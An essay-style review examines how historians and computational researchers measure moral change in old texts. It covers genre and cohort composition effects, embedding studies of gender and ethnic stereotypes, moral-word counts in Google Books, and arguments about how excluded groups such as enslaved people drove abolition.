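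The Corpus of Historical American English is designed to keep its genre mix steady. Fiction makes up 48 to 55% of every decade, so that changes in the data are not, as VARIENG's *Basic structure* puts it, "artifacts of a changing genre balance". This is an advantage over Google Books, but the corpus's other genres are less balanced in the early decades. Fiction is 54% of the words in both the 1810s and the 1820s, while magazines rise from 7% to about 25% and non-fiction books fall from 38% to 21%. Neither decade includes newspapers. A moral word that was more common in magazines than in non-fiction books would therefore seem to spread in the 1820s, even if its use within each genre had not changed.

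*Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) measures changes in how Japanese books associate words with men and women, and uses a weaker check. The researchers ranked ten genres by size in each year and compared each year's ranking with the next. The average correlation was 0.966, where 1 means an identical ranking, so they concluded that changes in the mix of genres were unlikely to explain their results.

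But ranks can stay the same while shares change a lot. If the largest genre grew from 30% to 45% of the corpus, it would still rank first. Small yearly changes in rank can also add up. In a ranking of ten, one swap between neighbours lowers the correlation to about 0.988, so a correlation of 0.966 corresponds to roughly three such swaps a year. Over several decades, these swaps could completely reorder the genres, although the same few genres may have kept trading places. The researchers' graph of the actual shares is better evidence than the correlation, and applying Kitagawa's formula to those shares would be better still.

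Even within a single genre, the topics covered can change, and this can affect how often a word appears. *Quantifying the dynamics of topical fluctuations in language* (2018) collects warnings about this from linguists, including Benedikt Szmrecsanyi, who studied when English writers choose "the decision of the committee" over "the committee's decision". Part of the change over time came from what he called "environmental changes in the textual habitat". The amount of news coverage given to organisations and other collective bodies had changed in his corpus, which affected how often "of" appeared. Counts of "duty" or "cruelty" in the news could be affected in the same way if newspapers began to print more court reports.

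### When new authors replace old ones

Some composition effects are real moral change. In a variant of Example 1, group A is everyone born before 1850 and group B is everyone born later. As the older people die, B grows from 10% to 50% of both the population and the texts. Support for the reform in the population rises from 24% to 40%, even though no individual changes their mind. The arithmetic is the same as in Example 1, but the population changes along with the corpus, so the corpus gives the correct level of support in both years.

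Social scientists call this cohort succession, a cohort being the people born in the same period. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024) write in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement* that societies don't change their beliefs, but individuals do, "as does the composition of individuals in a population". A trend caused by a changing mix of people is an artefact only to the extent that the mix in the corpus changed differently from the mix in the population.

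*Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture* (Underwood, Kiley and colleagues, 2022) examined how much of the change in old books comes from this kind of replacement, using 10,830 works of fiction from 1880 to 1999. A program sorted the vocabulary into 200 topics, or sets of words that tend to occur together, and measured how prominent each topic was in each book. The researchers then tested whether the author's birth year or the book's publication year better predicted that prominence. For this test they used 5,572 books by authors who had lived in the United States for much of their careers, because a changing mix of nationalities could have created its own composition effect.

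Birth year was the better explanation for 54.7% of the variation that time could explain. Birth year, publication year and age are hard to separate because any two of them determine the third, so Underwood and colleagues also tried other methods. The figure was 56.5% when they left age out of the model, and 49.3% in a stricter test on authors the model hadn't seen. "About half" is therefore a safer summary than the "most" in the paper's title.

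The average hides large differences between topics, including some with moral content:

| Topic, as the researchers labelled it | Part of the time effect due to birth year | Variation between books that time explains |
|---|---|---|
| Late nineteenth-century moral obligation | 81% | 12.9% |
| Late nineteenth-century sentiment | 9% | 16.1% |
| Sexuality and erotica | 34% | 13.0% |
| Race relations, mostly in the US South | 72% | 1.9% |
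| Religion, mostly Protestant | 43% | 1.8% |

The language of moral obligation seems to have faded mostly as younger generations of novelists replaced older ones, while novelists of all ages dropped late Victorian sentiment at around the same time. The percentages for race and religion mean much less, because time explains so little of the variation in those topics. The topics also measure what novelists wrote about and how they worded it. A writer could describe race relations at length from any moral position.

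Individual authors also changed. For writers with at least three dated books, the researchers compared a model in which authors keep returning to a settled habit with one in which changes carry over to the next book. The first model fitted better for 57 topics and the second for 128. But the pace of change dropped steeply with age.

*Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* reaches a similar result with more than 23,000 books in English. It uses the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that Frank shows is the same product rule as Kitagawa's. Turnover among authors mattered more than change within careers, and new authors arriving had almost twice the effect of old ones leaving. In simulations, the difference between arrivals and departures came from the unequal lengths of authors' careers.

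Word meanings follow a different pattern. Kamath, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic change in adults is not primarily a generational phenomenon*, studied 7.9 million speeches made in the US Congress between 1873 and 2010. They tracked words such as "alienation", which once usually meant the sale of land and later a feeling of estrangement. If meanings changed only as generations replaced each other, a speaker 20 years older than the rest of the chamber would use words as the chamber had used them 20 years earlier. The actual lag was about three years, and older members sometimes led the change.

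This is compatible with the findings on fiction, because a senator can pick up a new sense of "alienation" without changing an opinion, and politicians have strong reasons to sound current. The difference between usage and opinion matters for methods based on word embeddings, which track which words appear near each other. If "slavery" starts appearing near different words within a few years, usage could be changing quickly among people whose moral views are changing slowly or not at all.

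Surveys measure opinions more directly. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey analysed 56 questions asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question, they compared a model that used only people's birth cohorts with one that also let every cohort change over time. Where the cohort-only model does nearly as well, cohort replacement accounts for most of the change. This was more common for sensitive questions, which people find hard to discuss. Many moral questions are sensitive, so replacement may be especially important for them. Attitudes to homosexuality are a partial exception, because earlier research found that many adults changed their minds about it.

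In each year, a group's share of the corpus should match its share of the population. Keeping the balance of men and women steady therefore removes a distortion, since their shares of the population hardly change. But the balance of birth years shifts as younger cohorts replace older ones, so keeping it steady would remove real moral change.

Authors' ages also affect when a moral change appears to happen. If novelists form their views by 20 and publish at 50, a shift in the books of the 1920s may have begun in the 1890s, and a researcher who looks for its cause in the First World War will be looking a generation too late. Underwood and colleagues note that the early experiences that shape authors' views leave few traces in the historical record. Free European collections over-represent authors who were already old, which can add to the delay and make the early twentieth century look more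 old-fashioned than it was.

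## Do published findings about moral change hold up?

The best-known studies of moral change in old texts report that moral language declined in the twentieth century, stereotypes of women weakened, portrayals of many other groups stayed about as negative as before, and writers came to treat slavery as a vice. Some of these findings also appear in collections with a different mix of texts. Others are based only on Google Books, and two studies reach different conclusions about the portrayal of Asian people.

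### Moral words in twentieth-century books

Kesebir and Kesebir (2012), in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined*, counted moral words in American books over the twentieth century. They expected a decline because American culture had become more individualistic, and general terms such as "virtue", "decency" and "conscience" did become rarer. The columnist David Brooks, quoted in Christianity Today's *The De-moralization of American Culture*, puts the drop in use at 65% for "bravery", 58% for "gratitude" and 55% for "humbleness".

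These counts measure how often books mention a virtue. People can be just as grateful in a decade when fewer books use the word "gratitude", so the result only weakly supports the wider story of moral decline. Prinzing, writing for Wake Forest University, calls that story "popular, if perhaps overstated".

Scientific writing also took up a growing share of Google Books, and scientists rarely write about bravery. Suppose technical books grew from 10% to 40% of all words and never used the word "bravery". Its frequency would fall by a third even if every other author used it as often as before. To produce the whole 65% drop, technical books would have to reach about 69% of all words, which seems far too high. The growth of scientific writing therefore probably explains part of these declines but not the largest ones. Changes in the mix of other books could explain more. If "bravery" appeared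 mainly in war memoirs and adventure stories, for example, a fall in their share could account for the whole drop.

Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019) searched more widely in *Twentieth century morality*, tracking 304 moral terms, good and bad, in all of Google's English books from 1900 to 2007. They scaled each term's frequency so that its peak year equaled 100, then averaged the terms in each set, which gave rare words the same weight as common ones.

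| Set of words | Path from 1900 to 2007 |
|---|---|
| General morality ("good", "evil", "wrong") | Steep fall to about 1980, then a steep rise |
| Purity | Steep fall to about 1980, then a rise |
| Group loyalty | Steady rise |
| Harm and care | Gentle fall to about 1960, with bumps around the world wars, then a steep rise from about 1980 |
| Authority | Fall to about 1950, rise to the late 1960s, then a fall |
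| Fairness | No reliable path |

The fairness set failed a basic consistency check. When the researchers split its words into two random halves, one half tended to rise when the other fell (a correlation of −0.82), so the set's average means little. The other five sets passed easily.

The peak in authority words came mostly from terms such as "defy", "dissent" and "rebel". The dictionary classes these as vices, but a student radical in 1968 could have used all three approvingly. The peak shows that books discussed rebellion more, but not whether their authors supported it.

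The two studies disagree about the end of the century. Kesebir and Kesebir described a decline, while Wheeler and colleagues found that general moral language had been recovering since about 1980. Part of the difference comes from method. Kesebir and Kesebir looked for steady rises and falls, and a straight line fitted to a long fall and a short recovery still slopes down. In Wheeler and colleagues' data, a straight line accounts for 84% of the variation in general moral language, and allowing for a bend adds about 10 percentage points. Wheeler and colleagues also counted words for vices and included books from outside the United States.

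Wheeler and colleagues suggest that the recovery reflects the revival of social conservatism under Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher. The growth of fiction in Google's English data after 1975, from an estimated 5% to about 35%, is a rival explanation. Characters in novels call things good, bad and wrong all the time. If a word were twice as common in fiction as elsewhere, this shift alone would raise its frequency by 29%:

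(0.65 + 0.35 × 2) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 2) ≈ 1.29.

The shift may have been smaller in the 2012 version of the data, which Wheeler and colleagues used. They left replication in other corpora to future research.

They did consider scientific writing, and argued that more neutral prose should have made all moral language less frequent, whereas some of it became more frequent. But the set of words that rose most steadily was the one for group loyalty, which includes "group", "nation" and "foreign", and social scientists use these words often. More academic writing would therefore tend to raise this set while lowering "good" and "evil", which is what happened until about 1980.

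### Stereotypes of women and Asian Americans

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018), in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes*, used word embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990. They describe the source as the Corpus of Historical American English (COHA) combined with a genre-balanced set of Google Books. For each job title, they compared its distance from words for men, such as "he", with its distance from words for women, such as "she":

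score = distance from men's words − distance from women's words.

If "nurse" lay 1.0 from the men's words and 0.8 from the women's, it would score +0.2, a lean towards women.

The researchers then checked the scores against census figures on who held each job. Jobs with a larger share of women scored higher in every decade, though a single line fitted to all the decades explains only 24% of the variation in scores. Letting the line shift from one decade to the next raises this only to 30%, so a given score corresponded to roughly the same share of women in 1910 as in 1990. Scores for jobs held equally by men and women leaned towards men in every decade, but this bias affects the level of the scores more than their trend.

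Census data can confirm only facts about work. "Nurse" may sit near "she" because most nurses were women, whatever authors thought of women's abilities. Garg and colleagues therefore also compared the gender associations of adjectives with surveys from 1977 and 1990, in which people rated words such as "headstrong" and "fickle" as typical of men or women. The correlation was statistically significant but weak, explaining as little as 10% of the variation.

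The sharpest change in how books described women came between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the women's movement. From 1960 onwards, words for competence, such as "intelligent" and "logical", became more associated with women, at a rate that would have closed the gap with men soon after 2020. Words for physical appearance showed no significant change.

Women's share of authorship was also rising in those decades, so part of the shift may come from the changing mix of authors. The main analysis pools male and female authors, so it can't rule this out. The best support comes from Underwood, Bamman and Lee, who reported a similar finding about fictional characters using a different method and collection. Their finding held up despite changes in authorship.

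Garg and colleagues used surnames to represent ethnic groups, including twenty surnames, mostly Chinese, for Asian Americans. In 1910, the adjectives most closely tied to those names, relative to white surnames, included "barbaric", "monstrous" and "cruel". By 1990, they included "inhibited", "passive" and "sensitive".

Here the researchers could compare the text with a rare series of attitude surveys. In 1933, 1951 and 1969, psychologists asked Princeton students which traits they associated with various nationalities. The students' answers about Chinese people explained 15% of the variation in the embedding scores. Changes in their answers between 1933 and 1969 explained 47% of the variation in how the scores changed. The 47% is the most direct evidence that embeddings can follow a change in attitudes over several decades, but it comes from 15 traits at most. Princeton also admitted no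 women as undergraduates until 1969. Published books and Princeton students are both elite sources, so a match between them can't show what most Americans thought.

The surname method's lists of typical Black and white surnames were almost identical, so the researchers' history of ethnic stereotypes in the United States leaves out Black Americans, the people whom slavery and segregation affected most.

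### Two centuries of group stereotypes

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, avoided the surname problem by using words for the groups themselves. They covered 14 groups, including Black, Irish, rich, poor, old and fat people, in Google Books from 1800 to 1999. For each decade, they found the ten traits most strongly tied to a group compared with a contrasting one, such as poor people with rich people. They averaged present-day ratings of how positive or negative those traits are.

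On average, only about a third of a group's top ten traits carried over from one decade to the next, but the average rating showed no significant trend for nine of the 14 groups. Among the other five, only the portrayal of poor people became more positive. It had started from a very low level, and "helpless" was their top trait in all 20 decades.

This conflicts with the Princeton surveys. In 1933, 75% of the students chose "lazy" as a trait of Black Americans and 84% chose "superstitious". In a follow-up between 2000 and 2007, the figures were 11% and 3%. Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that students had become unwilling to admit prejudice, while books still revealed it. That is plausible, since students in the later surveys were reluctant to report any stereotypes.

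The books could also make prejudice look more persistent than it was. Embeddings largely don't capture whether an author agrees with the associations on the page, so a 1990 history that condemns racist caricatures can add to the measured prejudice because it has to describe them. Reprints also carry old attitudes into later decades, but they are less likely to explain the whole result, because Charlesworth and colleagues found similar patterns in COHA.

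Charlesworth and colleagues also disagree with Garg and colleagues about how the portrayal of Asian people changed. Garg and colleagues found that words for outsiders, such as "barbaric", steadily lost their association with Asian surnames, except around the Second World War. Charlesworth and colleagues found that the portrayal of Asian people became less positive between 1800 and 1999. The studies differ in period, word lists and ways of identifying the group, and any of these could explain the disagreement. The surnames, which are mostly Chinese, probably refer to named individuals, including immigrants and their descendants, while a word such as "Asian" will often refer to people abroad. Until someone runs both methods on the same texts, neither trend is safe to cite as a change in attitudes to Asian Americans.

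*Mechanisms upholding the persistence of stigma across 100 years of historical text* (Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler, 2024) later extended the approach to 58 stigmatised groups from 1900 to 2000. It fixed one weakness by using trait ratings adjusted for each historical period. Average negativity across the groups again barely changed in either Google Books or COHA, although negativity towards 25 of the 58 groups did change. The researchers argue that negativity can pass from one group to another, as when hostility in northern American cities shifted from European immigrants to Black migrants from the South after 1915.

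The trait lists give some reason for doubt. In 2000, the top ten traits for blind people and for gangs both include "lustful", "sloppy", "spiteful", "suave", "stingy" and "glum". It is hard to believe that writers thought of both groups as suave and glum. The earlier study has the same problem. Its 1990 lists for Asian people and Native Americans share seven of ten traits, again including "suave" and "glum". Charlesworth and colleagues suggest that writers disparaged non-white groups in similar ways, but that wouldn't explain the overlap between gangs and blind people.

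A more likely explanation is that these words are fairly rare, and embeddings place rare words less reliably. Charlesworth and Hatzenbuehler controlled for how common the words for some of the groups were, but that doesn't correct for how common the trait words are. If the same few unflattering words fill the lists for unrelated groups, some of the stable negativity comes from the method.

Other kinds of text give the finding some support. Kellogg Insight's *How have social stereotypes changed over the last century* describes related work by Charlesworth that added the *New York Times* archive and a huge collection of web pages. That work also found that the words changed more than the beliefs behind them. This makes it less likely that the result comes from Google's selection of books, but it could still come from the embeddings.

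### Slavery, democracy and cheerfulness

Xie and colleagues tested their method on two corpora, Google Books and COHA, but used only Google Books for their graph of "slavery" drifting into vice, because COHA was too small in its earliest decades to contain all the moral words they needed.

Their method sorted the dictionary's virtue and vice words correctly 89% of the time on average across the 20 decades. This shows that virtue words appeared near other virtue words in both 1800 and 1990, but not that the method can recover what anyone in 1800 thought of slavery. The researchers relied on the curve's drop around the American Civil War for that. But people writing about slavery in those years would also have mentioned killing and rebellion, which are both vices in the dictionary. The word "slavery" could have moved towards vice because of the war, even if nobody had changed their mind about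 slavery.

The researchers also searched 10,000 common nouns for the largest moral shifts, with mixed results. "Propaganda" moved furthest towards vice, which fits its history, since it once referred to spreading the Catholic faith. But "cheerfulness", "candour" and "exertion" were also among the ten words that moved furthest in that direction. English speakers probably did not come to disapprove of cheerfulness. Perhaps the word stopped appearing in sermons and advice books, where it had often been used near words for virtues. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that they had no correct answers to compare these results with.

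"Slavery" is still a better case than "cheerfulness", because a great deal of other evidence shows that opinion turned against slavery. That evidence supports the direction of the curve, but the timing and speed, which a historian might want a computer to estimate, rest on a single corpus.

Another nineteenth-century example also relies on one source. The review *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases* describes a study by Rodman, who trained a model on 3,105 *New York Times* articles with "equality" in the headline. In the model, the words "social" and "equality" moved apart between 1855 and 1955. Writers had used "social equality" as a euphemism in arguments about racial segregation, and that usage was fading, so the shift doesn't show that Americans were losing interest in an equal society. Using one newspaper keeps the publication constant, but it records the language of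 only one newsroom. The sample is also small, averaging at most about 30 articles a year.

### Projecting present-day associations backwards

The newest large study uses a language model to score historical text. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, started from an experiment in which people today wrote down the first words that came to mind when they saw a prompt such as "smoking". If M of a prompt's T responses are moral words, P of them positive and N negative, then

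moral relevance = M / T

moral polarity = ½ + (P − N) / 2T.

Suppose "smoking" drew 100 responses, including 5 positive moral words and 15 negative ones. Its relevance would be 0.20 and its polarity 0.45, slightly on the negative side of neutral.

No scores from this experiment exist for earlier decades, so the researchers trained a program to predict them from text. It used two kinds of information from COHA's most recent decade: which words appear side by side, and how BERT, an older language model, represents each word in its sentences. They then ran it on every decade back to the 1850s, leaving out the four earlier decades because COHA has too few documents from them.

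The program's scores for present-day words it hadn't seen in training correlated with people's answers at 0.67 for relevance and 0.68 for polarity. It also ranked 117 categories, such as crimes and furniture, by moral relevance. Its ranking correlated with people's at 0.74, compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Today's models are much stronger and might well close that gap.

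In the historical results, diseases became more morally charged between the 1850s and the 2000s, while supernatural beings such as gods and devils became less so. That decline fits the fall in purity words that Wheeler and colleagues found in Google Books. It is useful support because it comes from a corpus with a steadier mix of genres and doesn't depend on simple word counts.

The historical checks are much weaker than the modern ones. Ramezani and colleagues confirmed that countries and alliances scored as more morally relevant, and more negative, in wartime than in peacetime, but the differences were small. They also showed that diseases scored far above randomly chosen words. The disease result offers limited support because the program learned what counts as moral from people in the 2010s, who associate many diseases with bad things, so it would tend to find the same associations in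 texts from 1850.

BERT adds to the problem because it was also trained on modern text. The scores could therefore be wrong by an amount that varies with the era, as the weather estimates from old German texts were. Thermometer readings revealed the errors in those estimates, but there is no comparable measurement to check the moral scores against.

### How far back do outside checks reach?

An outside check compares a text measure with evidence that doesn't come from the same texts. The table shows the square of their correlation, which is the proportion of variation they share.

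| Study | What the text measured | Outside evidence | Date of the evidence | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Gender of jobs, in news articles | Workforce data | 2015 | 50% |
| Garg and colleagues | Gender of jobs, in books by decade | Census | 1910–1990 | 24% |
| Garg and colleagues | Jobs tied to Hispanic surnames | Census | 2010 | 28% |
| Garg and colleagues | Jobs tied to Asian surnames | Census | 2010 | 7% |
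| Garg and colleagues | Traits tied to Chinese surnames | Princeton surveys | 1933–1969 | 15% |
| Garg and colleagues | Change in those traits | Princeton surveys | 1933 and 1969 | 47% |
| Xie and colleagues | Virtue or vice, in Google Books | Ratings of how pleasant words are | Published 2013 | 18% |
| Xie and colleagues | Virtue or vice, in COHA | Ratings of how pleasant words are | Published 2013 | 14% |
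| Ramezani and colleagues | Moral relevance, in COHA | Word associations | 2011–2018 | 45% |

None of this evidence predates 1910, and the earliest survey of attitudes is from 1933. Thirteen of the 20 decades that Charlesworth and colleagues covered ended before that survey. They defend using modern ratings for old words by citing a correlation of 0.88 between ratings from different dates, but that figure also comes from the Princeton surveys.

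Results for the nineteenth century therefore depend on the assumption that text and opinion were related in 1850 as they were in the twentieth century. Garg and colleagues tested a version of this assumption for women's jobs and found a fairly stable relationship over 80 years. But we can't assume the relationship was the same in earlier decades, when far fewer people could write and the range of publications was different.

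Researchers could extend some of these checks further back. The American census recorded occupations for free men from 1850 and for free women from 1860, so the test on women's jobs could cover another half-century. Referendum results are closer to moral opinions than job records are. In 1846, 1860 and 1869, New York's voters rejected proposals to let Black men vote on the same terms as white men, but support rose from under a third to nearly half. Nearly all the voters were white men, so the record is partial, though it includes many labourers and farmers who never published anything. A text-based curve for New York that missed this rise would be hard to trust.

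Laws are a weaker check. A law has a date, but it records what legislators agreed to, often after a long delay or a war. Researchers also tend to choose the law after seeing the curve. Garg and colleagues link a shift in the portrayal of Asian Americans to the 1965 Immigration and Nationality Act, and Ramezani and colleagues mark a 1970 anti-smoking law on their graph. Both links are reasonable, but twentieth-century America had so many important laws that one will fall near almost any bend in a curve. Wheeler and colleagues cite evidence that books can lag behind events by up to a decade, which makes it even easier to find a match.

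### Which findings are strongest?

| Finding | Evidence from text | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Books described men and women in increasingly similar ways | COHA and Google Books; separately, fiction from HathiTrust | Repeated, with different methods |
| Average negativity towards stigmatised groups barely changed, 1900–2000 | Google Books and COHA | Repeated, but with the same method |
| General moral words became rarer from 1900 to about 1980 | Google Books, in two studies | One corpus |
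| "Slavery" moved steadily towards vice from 1800 | Google Books | One corpus, though other history supports the direction |
| Diseases became more morally charged from the 1850s | COHA | One corpus |
| Moral language kept declining to the end of the century | Google Books | Contradicted by Wheeler and colleagues |
| The portrayal of Asian people improved | COHA and Google Books | Contradicted by Charlesworth and colleagues |

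The finding about men and women is the most secure. Census data, two surveys and research that separated male and female authors all support it. The finding about stigmatised groups has had more robustness checks than most, but its trait lists need closer examination before anyone relies on the finding.

COHA has a steadier mix of genres than Google Books, so repeating a result in COHA is a good test of whether a changing mix of genres produced it. This is a poor test of authorship bias, however, because both corpora consist mainly of professionally published English. A farm labourer or an enslaved woman who is missing from one is almost certainly missing from the other.

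## Did the people missing from the record drive moral change?

If labourers and enslaved people held much the same views as published authors, their absence leaves historians with a smaller sample and a wider margin of error. But if they helped to change those authors' minds, the surviving books show the change in views and omit much of what caused it.

Suppose that a wave of antislavery pamphlets raises opposition to slavery among British authors by 2 percentage points, that a slave revolt raises it by 6, and that the two always happen together. A researcher who knows only about the pamphlets will see opposition rise by 8 points after each wave and conclude that pamphlets were four times as persuasive as they were. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. Adding more of the authors' books wouldn't correct the mistake, because the measurements of authors' opinions are already accurate.

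### Anderson's argument from abolition

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks people outside the elite did much to cause moral change. Her 2014 Lindley Lecture, which the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* summarises, begins with John Newton, the slave-ship captain who became a clergyman and wrote "Amazing Grace". Newton was deeply religious while he bought and sold people, and looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the slave trade. He published his pamphlet against the trade in 1788, more than thirty years after his last slaving voyage.

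Anderson argues that powerful people easily mistake their own interests for what is right. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics podcast *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she describes the "endless volumes" in which American slaveholders claimed that enslaved people were better off than wage workers in the North. Many of them believed it, and debate with white abolitionists did little to change their minds. She thinks people's behaviour was much better evidence. Enslaved people kept escaping north, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved.

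This evidence matters morally to Anderson because she is a contractualist, which means she holds that the rules of right and wrong are those that everyone living under them could accept. Enslaved people who ran away, broke tools or killed and roasted the owner's pig showed that they didn't accept the rules they lived under.

Even opponents of slavery could reason badly about it. The French philosopher Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights at once, because the existing laws violated their rights. He thought slavery also violated rights, yet he proposed an emancipation so gradual that many people would have stayed enslaved for decades. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

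In *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, Anderson (2013) proposes a remedy she calls contention, in which people act to challenge the rules imposed on them. It includes argument as well as litigation, protest and revolution. She compares contention to a blind trial in medicine, which makes a conclusion more reliable but doesn't guarantee that it is true.

The comparison also gives Anderson a way to identify moral progress without assuming that today's views are correct. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, Anderson (2023) proposes judging the process that produced a change by whether it reduced bias or tested new rules in practice. By that standard, a collection of elite writing could show that opinion turned against slavery but would often lack the evidence to decide whether the turn was progress.

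In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) examines how freed people in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States disputed the terms on which they would work after emancipation. She concludes that they won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

Anderson defines contention so broadly that almost any moral change will include some of it. Her bolder and more testable claim is that debate among privileged people would not have been enough to produce such change. Most of her cases also ended well, but movements from below can fail or be reactionary.

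Newton is a difficult case for Anderson's argument. Captives plotted revolts on his ships, and his journal shows that he responded with irons and thumbscrews. He learned nothing from their resistance at the time. Anderson reasonably answers that people who can act with impunity can also ignore criticism, so resistance has to disrupt their lives before they learn from it. But then someone had to carry the protest from the ship to the British public, and they did much of this in print.

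### Trouillot and the Haitian Revolution

In August 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, began a revolt that led to the independent state of Haiti in 1804. Trouillot (2015), in *Silencing the past*, a book first published in 1995, uses the revolution to explain how power affects what becomes history. Overland, an Australian literary magazine, lists the four moments at which he thinks silences enter. Each has a counterpart in Haiti:

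1. **Making sources.** Most of the rebels could not write, while planters and officials wrote constantly.
2. **Making archives.** Governments and merchant families kept their own papers.
3. **Making narratives.** Historians of the age of revolutions wrote mainly about France and America. Trouillot points out that Eric Hobsbawm's well-known history of the period barely mentions Haiti.
4. **Deciding what mattered.** Later generations treated the revolution as a minor episode, which gave them little reason to look for more sources.

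The making of sources and the making of archives correspond to the early steps of the selection chain. The other two moments concern how people use an archive, but they can also affect a corpus, because libraries tend to scan what historians ask for.

Slaveholders also enforced some of the silence in the historical record. Gresham College's *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* describes the torture and execution of adults and children after a 1790 revolt in Surinam. Such punishments were meant to deter enslaved people from openly resisting, and even from learning to read.

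Trouillot's most original claim is that the Europeans who did write couldn't conceive of enslaved people planning a revolution and winning it. According to the passages quoted in Baruch College's *An Unthinkable History*, not even the extreme left in France or England had "a conceptual frame of reference" for the revolution. Trouillot cites a colonist who assured his wife, months before the uprising, that a revolt was impossible. If Trouillot is right, even a complete set of European pamphlets from 1791 would misrepresent what was happening.

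"Unthinkable" may be too strong. Planters feared revolts enough to pass harsh laws against them, and a bestselling French history of European colonialism had warned that a Black Spartacus might appear. Trouillot reads that passage as a rhetorical threat aimed at slave owners. Some Haitian sources also survive, including Toussaint Louverture's letters and the 1804 declaration of independence. But these are the words of leaders and their secretaries, and the aims of ordinary rebels are much harder to recover.

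### Which newspapers changed the language of abolition?

Little quantitative work has looked for the influence of marginal groups in old texts. In *Abolitionist Networks*, Soni, Klein and Eisenstein (2021) asked which American newspapers first used words in new ways and which followed. They used hand-typed text from newspapers published between 1827 and 1865 and divided the period into ten equal intervals.

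Their word embeddings have three parts: a general meaning for each word, an adjustment for the interval, and a further adjustment for the newspaper. For a word whose meaning changed between an earlier and a later interval, they calculated

lead of A over B = (similarity of A's earlier use to B's later use) / (similarity of B's earlier use to B's later use).

Suppose paper A's earlier use of "justice" has a similarity of 0.6 to paper B's later use, while B's own earlier use has a similarity of 0.4. A's lead is the ratio of the two, 1.5, which suggests that A used the word in B's later sense before B did. A lead of 1 means that neither paper led.

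Newspapers that published more, or earlier, could look like leaders by accident. To guard against this, the researchers made 100 copies of the data and randomly swapped words between newspapers in each. They kept a lead only if its score was higher than 95% of the scores for the same pair of newspapers in the shuffled copies, which left 435 leads.

| Newspaper | Who produced it | Role |
|---|---|---|
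| *The Liberator* | William Lloyd Garrison, a white abolitionist | Strongest leader, also follows |
| *The Lily* | Amelia Bloomer, a white campaigner for women's rights | Leads, rarely follows |
| *Provincial Freeman* | Mary Ann Shadd, a Black abolitionist in Canada | Leads, rarely follows |
| *Godey's Lady's Book* | Sarah Josepha Hale, white editor of a women's magazine | Leads and follows |
| Frederick Douglass's papers | Douglass, who had escaped from slavery | Leads and follows |
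| *National Anti-Slavery Standard* | The mostly white American Anti-Slavery Society | Mostly follows |
| *The Colored American* | Black editors in New York | Rarely leads or follows |
| *The Christian Recorder* | The African Methodist Episcopal Church | Rarely leads or follows |

The most striking case is the *Provincial Freeman*, which came out in western Canada and had few readers, yet the widely read *Standard* and Douglass's papers often followed its usage. *The Lily* led a change in the use of "justice", and *The Liberator* was its main follower. In the early 1830s the word appeared near words such as "judges" and "trial", and by the Civil War it appeared near "liberty" and "oppression". *The Colored American* rarely led, but it was ahead of *The Liberator* on "immediate" and "fight".

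These results fit the work of historians who argue that women and Black editors shaped abolitionist thought, but they don't show that the editors changed anyone's moral views. Some of the highest scores went to everyday words such as "growing", "writing" and "hoped". One of the strongest leaders was *Godey's*, a magazine that mostly stayed out of politics and probably didn't lead the moral case against slavery. One paper could also appear to lead another because it was slightly quicker to pick up a new usage that both took from a speech or pamphlet outside the collection.

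The shuffling test is weaker than it looks. For each word, Soni and colleagues chose the highest-scoring pair of papers from as many as 90 possible pairings, and only then checked it against the shuffled copies. The highest-scoring of 90 pairings will often pass by chance, even if a pairing chosen in advance would do so only 5% of the time. A fairer check would be to run the whole procedure on shuffled text and count how many leads each paper gets.

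They also deleted every article that shared a run of eight or more words with another. Otherwise, reprinted notices and advertisements could have produced false changes in meaning. But editors of the time often reprinted what they admired, so the deletion removed some of the plainest evidence of influence.

The collection also has gaps. White-edited papers survive in fuller runs, and the later years contain far more text. *Freedom's Journal*, the earliest known newspaper by and for Black Americans, closed too soon for the researchers to include it in the rankings. Soni and colleagues suggest that *The Colored American* and *The Christian Recorder* took part in a separate Black conversation. That is plausible, but *The Colored American* closed in the early 1840s, so it also had fewer chances to lead.

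More importantly for Anderson's argument, everyone in the network had a printing press. The study can show that a small newspaper influenced a large one, but it can't measure the influence of a woman who fled a plantation and never published anything.

### The case for studying elite opinion

In 1833, Parliament passed the law that ended British slavery, and fewer than one adult man in five could vote for its members. Researchers asking why Parliament acted therefore have good reason to study legislators and the people they listened to. That group left an enormous written record and may be a better subject for this question than the typical Briton of the time.

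Print also reached far beyond the elite. Within a few years of the campaign's start, Britain was "awash in pamphlets, poems, sermons, and images", according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), and people of different classes and religions boycotted sugar grown by enslaved workers. Figueroa and Fouka (2023), in *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, count about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery between 1788 and 1833. They cite an estimate that a fifth of British men over 15 signed one in 1833. These people didn't write books, but they signed arguments that others had written.

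The start of the movement fits this view well. Nine of the twelve founders of the main abolition society were Quakers, whose church had begun expelling slave traders in 1774. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview about his book *Moral Capital*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains the campaign through a small group who came together in the late 1780s, in circumstances that the American Revolution had created. Their letters and pamphlets are the sources a historian needs to understand them.

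Elite texts can help explain votes. Figueroa and Fouka applied the Moral Foundations Dictionary to MPs' speeches from 1832 and 1833. MPs with industrial interests used more language of care and fairness, relative to loyalty and authority, including in debates unrelated to slavery. They were also significantly more likely to vote for low compensation to slave owners and better conditions for freed people.

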